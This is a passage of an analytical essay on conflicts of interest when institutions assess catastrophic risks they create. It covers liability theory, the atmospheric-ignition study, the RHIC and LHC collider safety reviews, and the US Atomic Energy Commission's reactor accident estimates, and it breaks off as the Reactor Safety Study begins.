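# Conflicts of interest when institutions that create catastrophic risks also assess them

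## What the conflict is and why catastrophic risks make it harder to correct

The institutions that create a catastrophic risk often also estimate its size. Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and also decided which reactors were safe enough to license. Companies that build advanced AI systems now publish their own findings on how dangerous those systems are. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large that it would fall mostly on people outside the institution, and nobody could compensate them for it. The extreme case is an existential risk, which threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

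In self-assessment, the institution that creates a risk also assesses it, or picks and pays the people who do. Institutions do this because they usually hold the data and employ the experts. But it also gives the assessor a stake in the answer, since a high estimate can stop a project, cost money or end careers.

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers often have financial ties to drug companies. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave a widely used definition of conflict of interest in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), which Spevick (2003) quotes in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*. Thompson defines it as a set of conditions under which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare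 or the validity of research. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adjusted the definition so that the circumstances need only create a risk of undue influence, which means the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest ever sways anyone (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*).

Saying that an institution has a conflict of interest therefore describes its position and doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The committee insisted on this because outsiders can rarely establish what motivated a particular researcher, and the motives behind an institution's decisions are usually even harder to determine. Most secondary interests are also legitimate. They include promotion and recognition as well as money, and conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts more. For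 a weapons laboratory or a team working on a dangerous virus, the strongest secondary interest may be its mission.

A defence ministry might reply that national security is also a primary interest. The committee uses a separate term, conflict of obligation, for a clash between two duties when neither clearly outranks the other. That term may fit the decision to build a weapon, but it is a poor fit for estimating what the weapon would do, because the primary interest there is getting the answer right.

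Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee judges severity by how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the assessor has. It also considers what is at stake, how many people the consequences reach, and whether anyone independent reviews the judgement. An institution assessing a catastrophe it might cause will tend to have a severe conflict by nearly all of these criteria.

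### Where an interest enters an assessment

Suppose a company wants to run a chemical plant upstream of a town, and its own engineers assess the danger. The company's interest can influence the question they ask, the model and data they use, the findings they disclose, and how much risk they treat as acceptable.

The engineers might calculate the chance that a storage tank bursts. The town wants to know the chance of any poisonous release, including one caused by a tired operator or a saboteur. A correct answer to the narrower question can still mislead. People can make this kind of substitution without a financial motive. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Luke Kemp (2023) argues that the philosopher Toby Ord did so when he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000. Kemp objects that Ord mainly asked whether direct effects such as heat would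 make the whole Earth uninhabitable, although people could die out even if parts of it remained habitable.

Once the question is fixed, the engineers still have to choose which failure rates to use, such as the manufacturer's or those from older plants with worse records, and decide whether one fault makes another more likely. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* describes similar choices in research. Scientists with a financial interest may favour designs that promise marketable findings, and may unknowingly bias which subjects they enrol, how they interpret subjective data, or even how they read objective measurements.

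Disclosure matters separately, because even sound studies can add up to a misleading record if the unwelcome ones go unpublished. A 2003 review led by the physician Justin Bekelman, summarised in the trade article *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*, covered 37 studies of financial ties in medical research. Eleven of them found that industry-sponsored research tends to reach conclusions that favour industry. The other 26 did not necessarily find otherwise, since the 37 studies dealt with the extent of the ties as well as their effects. Bekelman mentioned publication bias as one possible cause, and Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, said that drug companies do not submit their negative results. This evidence comes from drug research, where there are many trials to count, and the same count cannot be made for catastrophes.

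Finally, someone has to decide whether a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a release is tolerable. No calculation settles this, and the people who profit from the plant have reason to set the limit differently from the people downstream. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives a current example of how far two groups' views of the same risk can differ. Inside an AI laboratory, a 10% probability of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a drug. The example shows that a number can sound routine to the people who work with it and intolerable to everyone else, though it doesn't show that the laboratories regard 10% as acceptable.

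At each of these points the distortion can be deliberate or unintentional. An executive who hides a damaging study is deliberately deceiving people. In motivated reasoning, a person who wants a conclusion looks for support for it, checks unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, and sincerely believes the conclusion. The Online Ethics Center considers unintentional bias potentially the more serious threat, because people who have it do not know that their behaviour has changed.

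Deliberate distortion often leaves a gap between what an institution believed in private and what it told the public, which documents or whistleblowers can expose. With motivated reasoning, the private and public estimates agree. A wrong estimate that everyone inside believed might also be an honest mistake, and a single case is seldom enough to tell which. A series of errors that all favour the institution is better evidence of motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning is also harder to deter, because penalties for lying have little effect on people who think they are telling the truth. Giving outsiders access to the data, or committing to a method before the results are in, could help with both deliberate distortion and motivated reasoning.

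### Why the usual corrections fail

If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on forty of them, anyone who kept a record can see that her forecasts were too low. Estimates of rare disasters can't be checked this way. Suppose an institution puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the true figure is 1 in 100, and fifty years pass without one. The probability of fifty quiet years is about 95% under the institution's estimate (0.999^50) and about 61% under the true figure (0.99^50). Those years therefore favour the institution's estimate by a factor of about 1.6, even though it is ten times too low. For an existential risk, the catastrophe itself would be the decisive evidence, and nobody would be left to record it.

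Theory does not fill the gap either. Kemp writes that the study of global catastrophe lacks proven tools for telling when a crisis could grow into a global calamity, and that even the best forecasters of geopolitical events lose their accuracy beyond about a year. This leaves the assessor with a great deal of discretion, which makes a conflict severe under the Institute of Medicine's test. The Institute's committee also considered the objection that others should judge a professional's decision and ignore the interest behind it. It answered that many of the people affected cannot judge the decision, and that those who are competent to judge it may not be able to do so until the damage has occurred. The medical profession can learn from that damage and treat later patients better, but a large enough catastrophe may leave little to apply the lesson to.

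Expert review, the other ordinary check, is limited by a shortage of independent experts. Most people who understand a new reactor or pathogen learned about it by working on it, often for the institution under review or for one that hopes to build the same thing. The committee asked for independent reviewers with no conflicts of their own, but in a small field that can exclude almost everyone competent.

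### The limits of liability

Most of the harm falls on people who have no part in the decision. Economists' standard remedy is to make the creator pay for the damage, so that it takes as much care as the danger warrants, whatever it says in public. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows why this remedy fails when the damage exceeds what the creator owns.

In Shavell's model, a party spends *x* on care, and an accident that would cause a loss *L* has probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Society does best when the party minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss (probability times size). Spending on care should rise until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of expected loss. But a party with assets *y* can never pay more than *y*. If *y* is smaller than *L*, and the party cares only about its average financial result, it minimises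 *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead and spends too little on care. It also takes up the activity too often, because it compares the benefit with this smaller sum. In Shavell's examples, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, and an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

Catastrophic risks make this gap much wider. Imagine a firm worth $10 billion whose work has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. The firm can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected liability is at most $10 million a year, one hundredth of the loss it imposes. A safety measure costing $50 million a year that halved the risk would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million a year. It would reduce the firm's expected liability by at most $5 million,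 so a firm that responded only to liability would reject it.

Shavell's model assumes that the probability and size of the harm are known. When the firm has to estimate them itself, the cap on its losses also weakens its reasons to investigate. Any harm above $10 billion costs the firm the same $10 billion, so liability gives it no reason to find out whether the worst case is $20 billion or $1 trillion.

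A negligence rule can do better than some other legal rules. Under it, a party that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens, and Shavell shows that this stronger incentive can produce the right level of care even when the party's assets are somewhat less than the harm. The incentive fails when the assets are far less than the harm. The imaginary firm would not spend $50 million a year on proper care to escape an expected liability of $10 million. A court would also have to know what proper care was. That depends on the risk estimate, which the firm may be the only party able to supply.

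Compulsory insurance would in principle make the firm face the full $1 billion a year through its premium. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance leads to the right level of care only if insurers can observe how careful the firm is; if they cannot, a fully insured firm may take less care than an uninsured one. An insurer would also need its own estimate of the risk and enough money to pay a trillion-dollar claim. Direct safety regulation avoids the problem of the firm's limited assets, but it is limited by how well the regulator understands the danger. Shavell's earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that regulators' ignorance weakens regulation, that the chance of escaping a lawsuit or full payment weakens liability, and that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

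### The case against self-assessment and the case for it

None of this proves that institutions that create catastrophic risks assess them badly. Liability is only one of several incentives, and writers disagree about how effective the others are.

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the phrase "organised irresponsibility" for a condition in which many companies, agencies and experts jointly produce a hazard and none of them has to answer for it. Courts look for one culprit and a provable chain of causes, but modern hazards seldom have either. In Beck's account, the institutions that produce a hazard also have a large say in what counts as proof of it, so a self-assessment can follow every rule and still omit the danger.

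Kemp argues more directly that responsibility for every human-made catastrophic hazard is concentrated in a few powerful producers, whom he calls "Agents of Doom", and that these producers have done much to thwart society's response. He describes the fossil fuel case as one of "public risks and private benefits". Penguin's description of his 2025 book, *Goliath's Curse*, lists big tech and military-industrial complexes alongside the fossil fuel industry. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) extend the suspicion to the study of existential risk itself, whose dominant approach they regard as aligned with the interests of elites who add to the danger. Kemp's 2023 chapter supports the charge in some detail for fossil fuels, then applies it to all other hazards with little further argument. Concentrated responsibility also does not imply dishonesty, since a handful of states could own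 all the world's nuclear weapons and still estimate their effects correctly.

Defenders of self-assessment argue that people who design a system are likely to notice ways it can fail that an inspector would never think to ask about. The regulators' ignorance in Shavell's 1984 model supports their case. If an institution keeps its experts out of the assessment, the remaining assessors may be impartial but not understand what they are assessing. The Institute of Medicine's committee accepted a version of this argument. It allowed that a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery might help design an early trial of it, because the trial might not be safe without that person, but it wanted such cases to be exceptional and to come with safeguards.

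The defenders can add that creators would suffer in a catastrophe too, which gives them a real incentive to be careful, though it may be too small. A physicist who destroyed the world would kill her own family, and a company's limited assets wouldn't protect its directors from a pandemic. This incentive grows as the catastrophe gets larger, which is where liability is weakest. But a founder who stands to gain a fortune or a place in history might accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying for it, as some mountaineers do for less. Billions of other people would bear the same chance with no say and a far smaller share of the gain. Fear of disaster also won't restrain someone who has sincerely reasoned their way to a low estimate of the risk.

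Defenders also argue that institutions will assess their risks honestly to protect their reputations. This argument is stronger when others can find out that an estimate was wrong. If an airline understates its risks, crashes will reveal the error. A catastrophe may not happen within a working lifetime, so errors in estimating its risk have to be found through near misses, leaked documents and outside reviews. Concern for reputation therefore works best where the institution's own assessment is not the only one. It can also discourage honesty when admitting a danger would hurt the institution sooner than an unnoticed error would.

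If the sceptics are right, errors will tend to favour the creator, and the creator will reduce the danger mainly under outside pressure. If the defenders are right, insiders should often be the first to see a danger and act on it. The accuracy of an institution's assessment also may not match how cautiously it acts, since it may publish a figure that is far too low and still spend heavily on precautions, or estimate the danger correctly and continue anyway.

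## Physicists assessing their own experiments, from the first atomic test to CERN

At least three times since the 1940s, physicists have had to assess whether an experiment they were about to run could destroy the world. Each time, most of the assessors either belonged to the project or hoped to learn from it, and they concluded that it was safe. Nothing since has contradicted them, but the quality of their reasoning varied, and the published assessments contain some surprising mistakes.

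### The first atomic bomb and the atmosphere

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, but it also briefly produces temperatures at which light nuclei can fuse, as they do in the Sun. Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist who hoped to use that effect in a much larger "super-bomb", suggested that nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse too. If each pocket of burning air heated the next enough to ignite it, the reaction would spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos, took the question to Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists. They decided to continue developing the bomb while their colleagues calculated the danger.

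The science writer Philip Ball recounts in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that Hans Bethe, who ran the theory group, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Teller then worked through the problem further with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Their report, LA-602, stayed classified until 1973. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates it to 1946, the year after the first test, so the report records an argument the project had already acted on.

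The three men compared how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot air would lose it as radiation, which mostly escapes because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the men deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that the nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even so, the air would lose energy faster than fusion released it at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to those temperatures.

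"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nitrogen fusion reaction to spread through the atmosphere. It allowed a distant possibility that some more complicated form of burning could sustain itself, and called further work highly desirable because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

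LA-602 gives no probability. The famous figure of three in a million comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a number. He asked Bethe through an intermediary, and Bethe thought the figure far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

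It is also uncertain whether Compton gave the figure of three in a million at all. In Ball's account, Bethe believed that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent replies that Compton never corrected her, though he had every reason to if she had invented it. Compton may once have named three in a million as the risk he would accept, but that is not evidence of what anyone calculated.

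Neither the 1945 test nor the hydrogen bombs that followed ignited the atmosphere, as the physicists had expected, and the physical argument was strong enough for Bethe to call ignition impossible. There was little risk to reduce, and the project's precaution was to check whether ignition could happen. The project still had a conflict of interest, because its scientists believed they were racing Germany, and Teller wanted to build a weapon that would have been unthinkable if fusion could spread through the air. Secrecy may have made candour easier, because three physicists writing for their colleagues could mention a remaining doubt without fearing that a newspaper would print it or that Congress would cut their funds.

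### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island faced public scrutiny. They had built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light and recreate the hot mixture of particles that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader who asked whether the machine might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but that it might conceivably make a "strangelet", which he thought would be harmless. According to a later account in *Scientific American*, the exchange set off a wave of newspaper stories about disaster.

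Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally absent from nuclei. Some theorists have speculated that matter containing many strange quarks might be more stable than ordinary matter, and a small lump of it would be a strangelet. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it and grow. It could then capture electrons, become negative again and absorb another nucleus. In the worst case this would continue until the whole Earth had become a dense ball about a hundred metres across. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm.

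In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions that a disaster would require. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to come to rest, its most stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collider would have to be able to make it. They considered each condition unlikely, and thought RHIC less likely to make strangelets than the lower-energy accelerators that had already run without incident.

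Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, appointed the four reviewers himself. Physics Today's *Experts dismiss doomsday scenarios for RHIC* names them as Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek, then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They knew the subject well. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that Jaffe helped develop the idea of strange matter in 1984 and that Sandweiss led an unsuccessful search for strangelets at an older Brookhaven accelerator. But according to the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, every member either planned to take part in RHIC's research or wanted its results for his own theoretical work.

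Marburger had also made his own view plain. When Brookhaven National Laboratory announced the review, it already told the public that billions of years of cosmic rays had done the solar system no harm. According to the report on the laboratory's website, he asked the committee to collect "the arguments that address the safety" of each scenario, which is a narrower task than looking for ways the arguments might fail. Jaffe told an MIT newspaper in August 1999 that Marburger felt he had to take an "absurd" question seriously because ignoring it would have damaged the laboratory's reputation. Eric Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, cites the remark as a sign that Brookhaven saw the issue mainly as public relations.

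### What the Moon's survival proves

In September 1999, the committee concluded that theory alone "firmly excluded" a strangelet disaster. It also cited evidence from the Moon. Cosmic rays include fast-moving iron nuclei, which have been hitting iron in the Moon's surface for about five billion years. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer be there.

To put a number on this, the committee had to allow for a difference between collisions in RHIC and on the Moon. RHIC's nuclei meet head-on, so a new strangelet might be almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so a new strangelet would usually keep moving through the lunar soil and break up. The committee therefore counted only one lunar collision in a million. About 2 × 10^22 iron collisions have occurred on the Moon at RHIC's energy, which leaves 2 × 10^16. If the chance of a disaster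 were much above one in 2 × 10^16 per collision, the Moon would probably have been destroyed by now. RHIC's designers expected about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the chance of a disaster over the whole programme is at most about 1 in 100,000.

The answer depends heavily on which lunar collisions count as similar to RHIC's. These are the figures in the final version of the review:

| Lunar collisions treated as similar | Number that count | Upper bound on the risk from RHIC over ten years |
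|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at an older accelerator's energy | 10^22 | 2 in 100 billion |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^16 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10^17 | 2 in a million |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^11 | None |

The row closest to the actual experiment gives no assurance of safety. The committee preferred the first row because theory suggested that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies and that iron was nearly as good a test as gold. Those judgements are reasonable, but they come from the same body of theory that the evidence was supposed to back up.

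Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, tried to do better by considering heavy nuclei that collide with one another in space. If these collisions produced strangelets, some would drift into gas clouds that later form stars, and would eventually make those stars explode. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, the three physicists calculated that the risk from ten years of running RHIC was below 2 in 100 million. They had an interest too, since CERN was planning a similar experiment.

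Each team found a loophole in the other's argument. The CERN group pointed out that the Moon's survival is not evidence of safety if strangelets form only at rest between the colliding nuclei. The Brookhaven committee, in its revised paper, accepted that the CERN bound fails if strangelets last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years it takes a star to form. Such a strangelet would decay harmlessly in space but would have time to start growing on Earth. The committee thought both loopholes contrived but conceded that observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory bound.

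### How small a bound is small enough

Kent objected to the way both teams described their results. The CERN group's bound of 2 in 100 million, applied to a world population of about 6 billion at the time, allows an expected loss of up to 120 lives (0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000). Kent doubted that any government would have allowed RHIC to run if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives.

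The figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound, not an estimate of how many people RHIC would kill. It is compatible with a risk of zero, and Kent thought the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was right. He argued that anyone who relies on the bound alone must be willing to proceed even if the risk is as high as the bound allows.

Kent offered several standards for a sufficient bound. For the expected loss to be well below one life, the chance of disaster must be well below 1.6 in 10 billion. Under British rules for radioactive waste, which were stricter, a yearly chance above one in a million of killing about five people was unacceptable. Scaled to the world's population, that limits the yearly risk of disaster to about 1 in 10^15. Kent then supposed that humanity might last a billion years, with 10 billion people alive at a time and each living a century. Extinction would then prevent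 10^17 lives, about ten million times the number alive today, which lowers the limit to 1 in 10^22 a year.

The last of these depends on how much weight future people deserve, which Kent admitted was controversial. Other objections apply to all of them. RHIC had scientific benefits, and physics occasionally leads to discoveries that save many lives. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which a new risk is tolerable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid impact, perhaps 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that people are not normally entitled to impose an avoidable danger on others because an unavoidable one exists. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, although expected loss is a standard measure in risk analysis.

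Kent's stricter limits can sometimes be met. Physicists had also worried that a collider might trigger a collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would destroy everything the collapse reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that there had been about 10^47 comparable cosmic-ray collisions whose effects would already have reached us. The Brookhaven committee used that estimate to put RHIC's risk of triggering a collapse below 2 in 10^36. The strangelet bounds were weak because far fewer natural collisions closely matched the experiment.

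Both teams also misread their own numbers. The CERN group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound was 2 in 100 million per decade, or 1 in 500 million per year, and a risk of that size would probably destroy the Earth within that time. The Brookhaven committee described the CERN result as 100 million times lower than safety required, which would make a disaster about every five years acceptable. In the first version of its report, the committee also wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left a "comfortable margin of error", although the expected loss at that bound is 600,000 lives.

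After Kent complained, the committee refined its calculation and lowered its figure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. It removed the word "comfortable", declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and based its case mainly on theory. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) describes this as a considerable shift in the argument. Kent accepted the revision as an adequate scientific response. But he understood that the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

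These mistakes all made the machine look safer than the numbers justified, as expected from motivated reasoning. They don't look deliberate, since anyone with a calculator could find them. The teams also made some choices that made safety harder to show. The CERN group picked very unfavourable assumptions, and the committee published the loopholes in its own argument. The errors were in interpreting a small number when the stakes are enormous, and particle physicists have no special training in that. The revision did change who could check the conclusion. A lay reader can follow the argument from the Moon, but has to trust the physicists to accept the argument from theory.

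### Black holes at CERN

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) revived the fear that a collider might create a black hole, which Wilczek had dismissed in 1999. The Brookhaven committee had calculated then that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most about 10^-22 times as strong as the nuclear force, far too weak to form a black hole. That calculation assumed that gravity behaves the same way at tiny distances as at larger ones. Theories with hidden extra dimensions of space, an idea from string theory, allow gravity to be much stronger at tiny distances, and Johnson notes that they undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's assurance. Some physicists hoped that the LHC would produce microscopic black holes to study.

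By 2003 CERN's reviewers therefore accepted that the new machine might produce black holes, and argued instead that these would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. Most physicists trust the prediction, but nobody had observed the process.

In 2008 CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group added a third argument. Its members were John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann, all from CERN's theory group, and Igor Tkachev of the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. They relied on a paper by Mangano and Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who asked what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. The Earth's survival could not answer this question, because an uncharged black hole made by a cosmic ray would move fast enough to pass straight through the planet, whereas the LHC might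 make one slow enough to stay.

Giddings and Mangano studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast-moving black holes that cosmic rays might produce. They calculated how quickly a trapped black hole would grow under a range of theories. In some, it would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun died. In the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs or neutron stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe.

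The conclusion stayed the same for nine years while the reasons for it changed twice. A sceptic could take that as a sign that the physicists had settled on the answer first, but the new arguments also needed fewer assumptions. The argument from dense stars holds even if the LHC makes black holes and Hawking was wrong, which makes the 2008 case much stronger than the 1999 one. The earlier change is one reason not to take experts' certainty at face value, although the 1999 assurance concerned RHIC, a less powerful machine. Mangano also had a separate conflict of interest, because as a member of the group he helped to judge a case that rested on his own paper.

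### Who could have judged instead

Posner argued that career concerns can influence scientists' judgement wherever the science is uncertain, and that scientists can be as overconfident as anyone else. He also doubted that society gained enough from RHIC to justify even a slight risk of global catastrophe. He proposed that Congress require a federal board to review research in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable bounds on risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it.

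Disinterested experts are hard to find. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson reports CERN's claim that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. He observes that every potential expert witness has a personal stake, whether a career in science or a fear of falling into a black hole.

Opponents of the colliders went to court. In a suit against RHIC, the retired astronomer H. Kimball Hansen said in an affidavit that the CERN group's use of supernovae was "wholly faulty". In 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed, for lack of jurisdiction, a suit to stop the LHC. Johnson found that, as of 2009, no court had ruled on the merits of such a case. CERN has legal immunity in its host countries. In the United States, people can sue federal agencies only where Congress has allowed it, and the main law allowing such suits provides money after an injury, not an order to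 prevent one. Johnson thinks judges should hear these cases, and proposes ways for them to weigh an assessment without settling the physics.

Physicists reply that only they can judge such questions, and that anyone competent can check an argument based on the survival of the Moon or old stars under cosmic rays, whoever wrote it. In an exchange reported by the Harvard Crimson, the Harvard physicist Gerald Gabrielse answered Posner with the Moon argument, but Posner's book had already objected that a cosmic ray would scatter the nuclei it struck. Posner was right that this differs from a collider collision, though the Brookhaven committee had tried to allow for the difference in 2000.

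Open checking worked, up to a point. Kent, who had no part in RHIC, corrected both teams, though he had financial support from CERN at the time. He had also misstated the committee's weakest bound as 1 in 5,000, and he corrected it to 1 in 10,000 in 2015 after Johnson could not reproduce the figure. Most of the physicists who criticised the reviews still thought a disaster extremely unlikely. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, called the probability tiny but complained that those involved cared more about public relations than about complete objectivity. The weakness was that nobody had to act on a correction. Approval depended on the institution's first report, and the critics had no way to reopen it.

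### What safe operation can show

RHIC began running in 2000, and two Brookhaven physicists later argued that the programme was safe because its collisions had caused "no issue". Johnson objects that a strangelet might take years or decades to consume the planet, so early years without harm do little to rule out a slow disaster. By 2016 the laboratory had extended the programme well beyond the planned ten years, begun colliding copper and uranium as well as gold, and increased the number of collisions many times over, all without a new safety assessment.

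Even if a disaster would be immediate, a record without one is weak evidence against a small risk. If RHIC had carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe over its first decade, the chance of a decade without one would still have been 99.99%.

Spacecraft provide a better test, because they fail often enough for people to learn from the failures. In August 1999 NASA's Cassini probe, which carried plutonium, swung past the Earth on its way to Saturn. NASA had put the chance of an accidental re-entry below one in a million. That estimate included a probability of 3 in a trillion for software errors and 7 in 10 billion for errors in navigational design. Cassini passed safely, but within weeks NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter burned up in the Martian atmosphere because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones. That loss is a good reason to distrust a figure of 3 in a trillion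 for software, and Cassini's safe flight would not have revealed the problem. The loss doesn't show how likely Cassini was to hit the Earth, however, since an error would also have had to send it in exactly the wrong direction.

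## Nuclear power agencies that both promoted and regulated reactors

No collider has caused a disaster against which to check physicists' estimates, but nuclear reactors have melted down several times after officials and engineers published odds of an accident. In the United States, the first people to publish such odds worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC both to help private companies develop nuclear power and to ensure that their plants were safe. An official who exposed a serious danger therefore made it harder for the agency to help those companies.

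### The 1957 accident study and its unpublished update

In 1957 Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which would limit what reactor owners had to pay after an accident and have the government cover part of the damage. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how large the damage might be. Brookhaven, the laboratory that later built RHIC, produced the estimate. The AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740) dealt with the worst accidents possible at a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter for opponents of nuclear power, notes that the scenario put the reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city. The reactor would lose its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment building would fail.

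The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the study's estimates as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The Act capped liability for an accident at $560 million, less than a tenth of the estimated property damage. With this cap, Congress created the kind of gap between harm and liability that Shavell later described.

The AEC could not calculate how likely such an accident was. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the agency polled experts, settled on a probability of roughly one in a million per year for each reactor, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Thomas Wellock is the official historian of the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, though he is frank about the failings of both.

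In 1964 the joint committee asked for an update. Reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, and the new worst case was about 45,000 deaths. To put that figure in context, the AEC hired Planning Research Corporation to estimate the odds of a major accident from operating records. The records were so short that the firm could say only that such an accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year with 1,000 reactors running. A second attempt combined judgement with some failure data and produced odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless.

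The AEC published none of this. It had good reason to distrust the probabilities, but this did not justify withholding the estimated death toll, which had risen simply because reactors had become larger. The AEC turned down requests for the update from campaigners and from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska. It released the update in 1973, after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue. During the eight years before the release, the public had access only to the earlier study, which had estimated less harm.

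By then Congress was losing confidence in the AEC. At hearings on emergency cooling in 1972, opponents accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Its regulators became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, and its research and promotion went to a separate agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

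### How the Reactor Safety Study calculated the odds

Before it was abolished, the AEC had begun a much larger study, with mixed motives. Some of its technical staff wanted a tool for finding weaknesses in reactors. Its general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, hoped to "bury" WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey added a section comparing nuclear power with everyday dangers, and said of the study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

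The AEC chose an outsider, MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, to lead the project. Saul Levine of the AEC ran it day to day, mostly at the agency's headquarters. Almost a year before the draft appeared, Rasmussen told Congress that he expected a "fairly favorable" result.

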